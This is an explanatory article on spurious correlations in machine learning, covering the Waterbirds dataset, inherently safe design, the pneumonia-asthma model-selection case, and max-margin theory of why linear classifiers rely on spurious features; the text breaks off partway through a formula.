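# Choosing learning algorithms and inference mechanisms by their known failure modes to avoid spurious associations

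## Spurious associations, learning algorithms and inference mechanisms

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to examples. A spurious association is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training examples but fails where people later use the model. A model that depends on such a link can do well on ordinary tests and then make mistakes in actual use.

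Much of the research on spurious associations looks for the faulty link after training and tries to repair the model. Developers can also act earlier, because learning methods fail in different ways. For some methods, theory or experiment has already established the type of error and the conditions that produce it, before anyone trains on the task in hand. Such an error is a known failure mode, and a developer who knows about it can choose a method before deployment to avoid it. Inherently safe design in engineering takes the same approach, leaving a hazard out of a plant instead of guarding against it.

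### Training and testing on Waterbirds

The artificial data set Waterbirds illustrates most of the basic ideas. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classifiers that rely on the background of a picture instead of the object in it. The task is to decide whether a photograph shows a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The background therefore predicts the label very well, although the label depends only on the bird.

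The bird type and the background together divide the images into four groups, where a group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the counts:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
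| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

To train a model on these 4,795 images, the developer first picks a family of models, here a neural network called ResNet-50, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, small when the model assigns the correct label a high probability and large when it assigns a low one. An optimizer then changes the parameters in small steps to bring the average penalty down. The aim is

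θ̂ = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and n the number of images. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train a classifier. The formula has no term for the background, and it weighs every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land start out as 1.2% of what the optimizer is trying to reduce.

Developers test a trained model on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training. These usually come from the same source as the training data, so accuracy on them, called in-distribution accuracy, estimates how well the model will do on more data from that source. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues had an average in-distribution accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%. The training results did not reveal this problem, because the model had classified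 the training images of all four groups perfectly.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the gap. Consider a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water. It is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on every member of two groups. And however badly a model does on waterbirds on land, an average that gives them a weight of 1.2% cannot fall by more than 1.2 points on their account. (The test set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each type of bird, so the researchers weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The 97.3% is thus the figure that someone with ordinary held-out data would have seen.)

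*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for models trained by ERM, there is a trade-off between the spurious correlation a model learns and its test loss. This implies that learning the correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. A developer who compares two models on held-out data of this kind may therefore pick the one that relies more on the background.

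The errors from a spurious association appear under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from. On images where each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, which is chance level. Accuracy on such shifted data is called out-of-distribution accuracy, and a model's in-distribution accuracy may not predict it well.

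### What makes an association spurious

Statisticians define a spurious correlation causally, as one in which neither variable affects the other and the link comes from coincidence or a third variable. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces the term in the same way. Machine-learning researchers more often mean that the correlation does not last. *Change is Hard* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as one that is present in the training data but absent from the test data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for a correlation that there is no reason to expect to hold in the future as it did in the past.

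*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) shows how far the field has moved from the statistical sense of "spurious". It coded 287 papers by their grounds for calling a correlation spurious. Failure to generalize was the most common (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harmfulness (28%) and unlikeness to human judgement (18%); a paper could cite several grounds. Only 4% appealed to causation. The grounds often coincide. In a well-known case, a network that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the disease, no physician would use it for diagnosis, and relying on it would fail at a new hospital and could harm patients there.

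In two harder cases, whether a correlation is spurious depends on whether the word is used in its causal or its practical sense. The first, from Bell and Wang, is the correlation between the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, both of which depend on the phase of the moon. Damming the bay would not change the brightness of the night, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. Yet it reflects a stable fact of nature, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

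In the other case, a feature does cause the outcome, but its effect varies from place to place. Suppose that schooling raises income by an amount that depends on the local labour market. The link is causal, so it is not spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that learned its size in one state may still misjudge people in another. Census data show shifts of this form. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses 103,021 records from New York to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tests on 4,899 from South Dakota. The two states differ in the mix of people and also in how the recorded features relate to income. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) starts with Californian records and adds records from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different; the extra data make income predictions worse for most other states.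 Neither data set establishes which features cause income, so the causal effect of schooling remains an assumption here.

For someone who has to choose a training method, the practical sense is the one to keep. What matters is whether the predictions will hold up, and on that question the moonlight is fine and the schooling may not be. An association is spurious, then, if it holds in the training data but fails in conditions where the model will be used, and a core feature is one whose link to the label stays valid across those conditions. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) offers a formal version. Split the input x into two parts, x = (xᶜ, xˢ), such that

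P_train(xᶜ | y) = P_test(xᶜ | y) and P_train(xˢ | y) ≠ P_test(xˢ | y).

The part xᶜ contains the core features and xˢ the spurious ones. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear on a water background in training and 50% in the test set, while waterbirds look the same in both. In practice, failure is a matter of degree, as the schooling example suggests, although the inequality taken literally would count a feature as spurious for even the slightest drift.

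The definition can't be applied until someone specifies the conditions of use. Bell and Wang point out that one can always construct a distribution in which a given correlation is absent, and that researchers rarely say which distributions they have in mind. Even the moonlight model would fail if its sensor were under a street lamp. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which sorts the field's overlapping terms into a taxonomy, observes that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

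Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, according to *Navigating Shortcuts*. The formal definition in Ye and colleagues rules this out, because it requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label and to occur with more than one label. An experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) supports the claim in *Navigating Shortcuts*. Kirichenko and colleagues generated three versions of Waterbirds and trained the same network on each by ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with balanced backgrounds, 73.8% when 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird, and 38.4% when all of them did.

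A definition of spurious correlation can just as easily be too broad. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, counts a label and an attribute as spuriously correlated whenever P(label | attribute) differs from P(label). Applied to birds, that test would flag webbed feet as well as the water in the background. Training data alone therefore cannot separate core features from spurious ones, whether by the strength of a correlation or by its presence. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) likewise concludes that separating them in language requires domain knowledge.

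Causal knowledge is a large part of what one needs to judge whether an association will hold in a new setting, so the statistical sense of "spurious" remains useful as evidence. Eisenstein's example is the sentence "the pizza was amazing", in a collection of reviews where both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. The general argument is that a change of setting usually disturbs only a few parts of a causal system, and that the frequencies of things shift more readily than the meanings of words. Non-causal associations therefore tend to be fragile, while causal ones break only under more extreme changes. This assumes that the process that produces the label stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues make the assumption explicit in a worked example, where a new environment may change the input variables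 in any way but may change only the amount of noise in the equation that produces the label. That condition is violated if the effect of schooling on earnings differs between states.

Some features are also hard to classify as either core or spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that are necessary but not sufficient for it. For example, the "not" in "not good" determines whether a review is favourable, but "not" alone gives little indication of the label. A model should ignore irrelevant words but use words like "not" in context.

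### Data, learning algorithm and inference mechanism

An association in a data set is spurious relative to some conditions of use. A given model may use only some of the associations in the data, so *UNMASK* rightly distinguishes the presence of a spurious association from a trained model's dependence on it. Which associations a model uses depends partly on the learning algorithm. This term covers everything that turns data into a trained model: the model class, the loss, the optimizer, the stopping rule, and any regularization (methods that keep the model from fitting the training data too closely).

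Kirichenko and colleagues kept the algorithm and changed the data. Sagawa and colleagues also did the reverse. When they stopped ERM training after a single pass through the images instead of 300, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%, while the average slipped only from 97.3% to 93.8%. In another run they raised the penalty on large parameters ten-thousandfold, with a smaller step size to keep the optimization stable, and got 21.3% on the worst group and 95.7% on average. The images and the ERM objective were the same throughout. "ERM" on its own is thus an incomplete description of an algorithm, which may be part of the reason why two teams that trained the same type of network on 95% data report 60.0% and 73.8% for the worst group. (Kirichenko and colleagues generated their own version of the images, so the data may account for some of the difference.)

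The algorithm has this much influence because more than one rule always fits the data. For example, the line y = x passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), since the added product is zero at each point. At x = 4, however, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. An algorithm that returns the line has an inductive bias, a tendency to return some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Every learning algorithm needs such a bias, because the training data alone don't determine the outputs for new inputs.

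The version of Waterbirds with perfectly matched backgrounds poses the same problem. Classifying by background and classifying by bird both fit every training image, but they give different answers for a waterbird photographed on land. A model that used only the background would score zero on the mismatched groups, so the 38.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured suggests that the network learned something between the two rules. Ye and colleagues list inductive bias among the sources of spurious associations for this reason: when it favours the spurious pattern, the algorithm makes the problem in the data worse. The same training pipeline also does not always return the same solution, which is known as underspecification.

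An inference mechanism is the procedure that derives an answer from a model once the model has been trained or written by hand. Engineers often call any use of a trained network "inference", but the idea is clearer when the procedure is a separate piece of mathematics, such as Bayes' rule, which turns prior odds and evidence into new odds. In the Waterbirds training set, the odds that a bird is a waterbird are 0.30 to 1, and water backgrounds are 19 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1, or a probability of 85%, that a bird on water is a waterbird. Although the arithmetic is correct, that answer is badly wrong in a place where birds and backgrounds are unrelated, because the factor of 19 came from the training data and does not hold there.

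An inference mechanism can also add its own error. Suppose a camera takes two nearly identical frames of the same scene, and the procedure treats the two backgrounds as independent evidence. It multiplies by 19 twice and reports 99%, although the second frame contained no new information. Anyone who knows that the procedure assumes independence can predict the direction of this error and, in this case, its size.

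## The argument for designing the failure out in advance

Safety engineers distinguish between removing a hazard and controlling it. A hazard here is a property of a material or of the conditions of its use, and it remains until someone changes the material or the conditions. Hydrogen, for example, lifts an airship but burns easily. A designer can control the hazard by installing equipment to keep the hydrogen from igniting, or remove it by using a gas that does not burn. The second option is an inherently safe design. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) traces the idea to Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI, who set it out in 1978.

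Hendershot illustrates the alternatives with a lawn mower. The metal deck keeps feet away from the blade, a switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle, and training gets operators to wear steel-toed shoes. All three measures leave the blade in place, whereas a string trimmer cuts the grass without one. Hendershot says that removing the hazard is usually the most reliable course, although real systems have several hazards and need a mixture of measures.

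*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes risk, where an engineer knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where the probabilities and perhaps some of the outcomes are unknown. This distinction suggests that designing a failure out has a further advantage when its probability is unknown. Engineers who use hydrogen need some idea of how often sparks occur to judge whether their spark protection is good enough, but if they avoid hydrogen, the frequency of sparks hardly matters. Developers who worry about spurious associations mostly face uncertainty, because they seldom know how far the conditions of use will depart from the training data.

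### From chemical plants to learning algorithms

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) applied this thinking to trained models in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. They define safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty about harmful outcomes, and they point out that ERM addresses only risk. It lowers the expected loss on data like the training data, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the data the model is later used on will be similar.

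Varshney and Alemzadeh describe two related kinds of inherently safe design. A developer can require a model that people can read, so that someone notices when it has picked up a quirk of the data and removes the quirk. Or the developer can exclude features that do not cause the outcome, though the benefits of doing so have to be tested. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that either restriction may lower accuracy on ordinary held-out data.

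When IBM wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months, the developers insisted on a model in the form of decision rules. Because they could read the rules, they discovered that some of the most predictive features reflected contracts that obliged people to stay for a fixed period after IBM had acquired their employer. The pattern was real in the personnel records but would not hold in future.

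Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count explaining an opaque model after training as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. Suppose a neural network scores loan applicants and a second program approximates its scores with a short list of rules. Deleting a bad rule from the list does not change how the network scores applicants. The list may also omit something the network uses.

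The airship analogy fits readable models less well than it fits excluding non-causal features. People know that hydrogen is flammable before they build an airship, whereas the IBM team found the quirk only after training a model. Readability makes a hazard easier to find, but a person still has to remove it. Excluding non-causal features can remove the hazard before training, but only if the developer knows the causes.

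Varshney and Alemzadeh take their overall scheme from Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, who sorted 24 principles from the engineering literature into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A safety reserve is extra strength, as when engineers build a bridge to carry twice its maximum load. The counterpart in machine learning is to choose the model h that minimizes

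max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ),

where θ stands for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) is the model's expected loss under those conditions, and R\*(θ) is the lowest loss anyone could reach who knew θ. In Waterbirds, θ might be the share of waterbirds photographed on water. Training of this kind limits how far the model can fall short at the worst value of θ, but the background stays in the picture.

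A system with safe fail does no harm when it stops working, like a train that halts if the driver lets go of the handle. A classifier can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. It usually does so when the case is close to the decision boundary, where the prediction flips, but Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this trigger is unreliable where training examples are sparse. There the position of the boundary depends on the algorithm's inductive bias and not on data. If every waterbird in the training data was on water, a model may misclassify a waterbird in a forest even when that example is far from the boundary. Procedural safeguards, such as software that warns inexperienced users about mistakes in setting up training data or open data that the public can audit, lie outside the model.

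Choosing an algorithm in advance for its known failure modes is slightly broader than inherently safe design, because a developer can also choose a training method for the safety reserve it provides.

### The pneumonia project

The best-known case of such a choice comes from a mid-1990s project on health care costs, based at the University of Pittsburgh. Its researchers wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts selected 46 variables, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the methods on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

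The error rate was the fraction of patients predicted to survive who died, a measure that suited the decision. When the models selected roughly the safest 30% of patients, the error rate was below 1.5% for all eight models. No two methods differed by more than one percentage point across the range examined.

Every patient in these data had been treated in hospital. To apply the results to treatment at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They stated the assumption openly. A trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random would have produced better data, but it would have been unethical.

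*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the design of one of the eight methods, which produced if–then rules. One program generated a large set of rules, such as a rule that patients under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood are at low risk. A second program then selected among them, using a penalty for each patient labelled low-risk who died. When that penalty was 30 times the penalty for the opposite error, the selected rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk. Fifteen of them died, close to the 1% that the project's clinicians thought appropriate.

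On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner also found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than patients in general. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports this finding. Neither of the 1990s papers prints the rule, but Caruana had worked on the original project. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that kept them alive. Testing on held-out data could not expose the problem, because the test patients had been in hospital too.

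The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. The team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had found it, though nobody had observed it directly in a network. Asthma alone would not have ruled the networks out, since the researchers could have retrained them without asthmatics, for example, or deleted the asthma variable. But the researchers could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team therefore decided to proceed only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, which assigns each feature a weight and adds up the results.

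Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, so choosing that algorithm did not keep the spurious association out of the model. It did let a doctor see the negative weight next to "asthma" and change it to zero or a positive number.

Caruana and colleagues report a high price for this caution on one data set, where the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome above one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) The figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. That study had 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. These are some of its results on 686 test patients:

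| Method | AUC, 1,200 training cases | AUC, 1,601 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with added techniques | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes (discrete variables) | 0.854 | 0.851 |
| Rule learner | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression's score of 0.774 looks like an accident. The method did much better with fewer cases, and the 2005 study suggests that the way it selected variables may have caused the drop. Two readable methods, the rule learner and simple Bayes, scored within 0.012 of the best network, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the larger hospital data set, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02. Choosing a readable model probably meant giving up much less performance than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

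Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 hospital patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. Logistic regression can represent only a steady rise or fall in risk as a feature increases. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, and their version also allows some pairs of features to interact:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which can be drawn as a heat map. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Because the prediction is a sum of these terms, the graphs are the decision rule, so they meet the condition that Varshney and Alemzadeh set. The model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such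 As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that the model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

The asthma pattern appeared again, and an editor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it without changing any other term. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and would edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

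Editing has limits. Correcting only the asthma term would still leave a patient who also has chronic lung disease with the reduction for lung disease. The hospital records also can't be used to determine how far to raise the asthma term, since they contain no asthmatics treated at home. Caruana and colleagues caution against reading the graphs as causal, because adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of correlated features.

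### Four premises

Generalized beyond these cases, the argument for choosing in advance needs four premises:

1. An algorithm's tendency to use spurious features can be stated before training.
2. A developer can tell whether the task has the conditions that trigger the failure.
3. An available alternative lacks the failure and brings no worse one.
4. Choosing that alternative largely settles how the deployed model behaves.

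A useful prediction made before training would name an algorithm, a property of the data and the kind of feature the model will rely on. The pneumonia project allowed such a prediction, but it does not help with choosing an algorithm, because any method that fits the hospital records well, the neural network and logistic regression alike, will assign asthmatics a low risk if asthmatics in those records seldom died. The argument requires algorithms to differ predictably in which features they use. This premise would be weaker if the differences vanished on realistic data, or if they depended so heavily on details of training that the name of an algorithm implied very little. The early-stopping result on Waterbirds already means that a prediction about "ERM" has to include the stopping rule. A prediction derived from a theorem would also be weaker if there were evidence that practical models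 violate the theorem's assumptions.

Knowing about a well-established failure mode is of little use to a developer who cannot recognize the conditions that trigger it. Cooper and colleagues knew in the 1990s that their data contained only hospital patients, and they wrote down the assumption that asthma turned out to violate. This was enough to justify caution but not to identify asthma as a problem. Evidence that the conditions depend on things nobody can measure before deployment, such as the strength of an association in a hospital that has yet to adopt the model, would count against developers' ability to recognize them. So would evidence that experts regularly overlook conditions in plain view. If Caruana and colleagues are right about chronic lung disease and chest pain, both are examples of such an oversight, since both were on the project's list of variables.

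Replacing a hazardous design can introduce a different hazard. Early refrigerators used toxic substances such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which were discovered much later to damage the environment. Hendershot therefore insists that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Similarly, a better learning algorithm may not exist if every candidate uses the same spurious feature, or other features correlated with it. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered the problem of correlated features in a study of loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname indicates religion and caste. Removing the surname does not guarantee fair decisions, because other features may be correlated with it.

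An alternative may also give up too much accuracy. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that each percentage-point reduction in hospital admissions among emergency pneumonia patients would save the United States $89 million a year, provided that outcomes for patients treated at home did not worsen. A cautious model that leads to many more admissions is expensive, and one that ranks patients badly can harm them. A fair comparison uses total harms in the conditions of use rather than held-out accuracy.

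The argument assumes that the choice of algorithm determines how the model behaves. An airship without hydrogen cannot catch fire from its lifting gas, whoever flies it, but logistic regression gave no such guarantee in the pneumonia project, where the data produced the asthma weight and a person had to correct it. The assumption would be doubtful if repeated runs of one algorithm produced models that behaved very differently, if changes in the data regularly affected behaviour more than changes of algorithm, or if further training after deployment brought the failure back.

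Even if the choice only partly determines behaviour, it can still be one protection among several. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes current safety engineering as a combination of inherently safe elements, safeguards and predictable human involvement. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with convincing calculations that a new ship is unsinkable and that lifeboats are not worth their cost. He argues that a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations might be wrong.

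## Why standard classifiers use spurious features even when core features suffice

Networks trained by ERM depend on the background in Waterbirds, even though the bird alone is enough to reach zero training loss. Their reliance on the background would be easier to explain if some of the birds were too blurred to identify. The background would then improve predictions on data like the training data, and any method that minimizes average loss would use it. For linear classifiers, researchers have explained why training favors spurious features even when core features suffice, in enough detail to test the first premise, that a developer can state an algorithm's tendency to use spurious features before training.

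### Maximum margins

A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum of the features, w·x. Its margin on a training example is y(w·x), where y is the label (+1 or −1), so a positive margin means a correct answer. Data are linearly separable if some choice of weights makes every margin positive, and in that case many choices usually do. The max-margin classifier is the solution of

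minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where the squared norm ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

Developers who train with logistic loss get something close to this classifier without intending to. The loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent on separable data keeps enlarging the weights. An example's influence on the next step is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. After long training, the examples with the smallest margins have almost all the influence, and the weights turn towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights converge to this max-margin direction, and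 most of the theory below builds on their theorem.

### A task that should be easy

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the failure in tasks where nothing obvious could cause it. They imposed five constraints, each of which excludes a simpler explanation:

| Constraint | Explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
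| The core features determine the label perfectly | The spurious feature adds information that the core features lack |
| The core features have the same distribution everywhere | The objects themselves become harder to recognize, for example when something hides part of them |
| Within each class, core and spurious features are independent | A geometric relation between the two holds in training and breaks in use |
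| The spurious feature takes only two values in training | Many weak spurious features add up to a strong one |
| The input keeps core and spurious features separate | The model cannot disentangle features that arrive mixed together |

The smallest task of this kind has one core feature, equal to the label, and one spurious feature of size B whose sign usually matches the label. That gives four points, like the four groups in Waterbirds. With weights w_c and w_s, the points where the spurious feature agrees with the label (the majority) require w_c + B·w_s ≥ 1, and those where it disagrees (the minority) require w_c − B·w_s ≥ 1. Adding these constraints gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest-norm solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The solution is the same whether the spurious feature agrees with the label 51% or 99% of the time, because the constraints depend on which points occur, not how often.

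The max-margin classifier thus ignores the spurious feature here, but it does not do so on real images. Nagarajan and colleagues used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They converted each image into 50,000 random features, which made the classes separable without any other feature, and then appended one spurious number. In the test data, that number always indicated the wrong class. The more strongly it had correlated with the label in training, the lower the max-margin classifier's test accuracy was.

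### Geometric skew

The four points lack the variety of real data. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm a classifier needs to fit the training set from core features grows with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but they do not prove that the growth must happen. Fitting the minority alone therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole training set, a gap they call a geometric skew. A classifier can then keep its norm smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features mainly for the minority.

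An idealized example shows the size of the saving. Suppose that each of 100 training points has its own private feature, which has size 1 for that point and is zero for all the others. A spurious feature, also of size 1, agrees with the label on 90 points. Without it, every private feature needs a weight of size 1, and the squared norm is 100. If the spurious feature has weight s, the 90 majority points already have a margin of s and need only 1 − s from their private features, while the 10 exceptions need 1 + s. The squared norm is

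90(1 − s)² + 10(1 + s)² + s²,

which is lowest near s = 0.79, at about 36.6. The max-margin classifier therefore relies heavily on the spurious feature and memorizes the exceptions. A new point has none of the 100 private features, so its prediction follows the spurious feature alone.

The idealization omits what the members of a class have in common, which is what a core feature captures. If the points also share a core feature of size 1 that always agrees with the label, the best solution gives it a weight of 0.97, the weight on the spurious feature drops to 0.02, and new points are classified correctly. If the core feature is only a tenth of that size, the spurious weight is 0.58 and the core feature contributes only 0.27 to each margin. A new point on which the two features disagree then gets a margin of −0.31 and is misclassified, even though the core feature is never wrong. A sufficient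 core feature therefore prevents such errors only if the classifier can use it without a large weight norm.

The first theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues covers every task that meets their constraints. For a spurious feature of size 1, and leaving out some small constants,

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_s ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1,

where w_min and w_all are the smallest core-only weights that fit the minority and the whole training set. As the minority shrinks to nothing, w_s approaches 1, and reversing the feature turns a margin of 1 into −1. When the two norms are equal, w_s is at most zero. Between these extremes the bounds are loose. For the 100 points with private features only, the lower bound is negative. With one exception instead of ten it rises to 0.37, when the true value is 0.97. The theorem was meant to show the direction of the effect, and it cannot be used to calculate the amount.

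The effect can be large in ordinary tabular data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from people's measurements and habits, on a sample in which taking public transport matched the label for 581 people and conflicted with it for 10. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where the feature matched the label and 57.2% where it conflicted.

They also found failures of this type in ResNets, the kind of network used on Waterbirds, although the geometric argument is only informal for these networks. In one experiment they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs, and in half of the training images the colours indicated the class. Accuracy dropped by at least 10 percentage points when the colours no longer did so. In another, they tinted 99.9% of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy dropped by at least 20 points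 on all-green test images. The difference between the two colour channels contained a copy of the picture, positive in the blue images and negative in the green ones. Checking whether colour predicted the label would not have revealed this problem, because the two were unrelated.

The dependence on feature size has since received a more general treatment. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study logistic regression fitted to the internal features of a trained network. They rewrite the squared norm as

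Σ vₖ²/λₖ,

where λₖ is the variance of the data along direction k and vₖ is the weight after rescaling every direction to unit variance. Directions with high variance are cheap, so the max-margin classifier leans towards them. Rescaling the data in this way before training, known as whitening, removes the advantage. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization, which scales each feature separately. Standardization, a routine step, had therefore made the result about 10 points worse.

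On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related and negation words are the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference. It did shift the classifier towards directions of lower variance, but negation words may not lie along high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the spurious feature does. The theory predicts a bias towards high variance, and whether this favours spurious features depends on the data.

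### Statistical skew

In the four-point task the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent reaches that classifier only in the limit. At the first step all examples have equal influence, and the weight on the spurious feature moves in proportion to (2p − 1)B, where p is the share of examples on which the feature agrees with the label. Later steps reduce its relative importance, but they get smaller as the margins grow. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly for the loss e⁻ᵐ, which behaves much like logistic loss. With B = 1, after training time t,

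w_s/w_c = [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)] / [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

For p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Their second theorem shows that, in every easy task without geometric skew, the relative contribution of the spurious feature shrinks only as fast as 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. They call this cause of failure a statistical skew.

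A leftover weight of this size doesn't necessarily cause errors. In the four-point task at t = 100, the classifier still gets every point right unless the spurious feature is about four times its training size. In harder tasks, the core features provide smaller margins, so the same leftover weight is more likely to cause errors.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues included each of 30,000 MNIST images once with each value of a spurious feature, so that the feature no longer correlated with the label. They then repeated the examples on which the feature matched the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Repetition adds no new points and so creates no geometric skew, but the network trained on the enlarged set was more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than the one trained on the balanced set. They found the same result on CIFAR-10, but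 there even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust, and they suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

The factor from the first training step reappears in Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They analyse very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the parameters, and prove that the spurious feature dominates early training if

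βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

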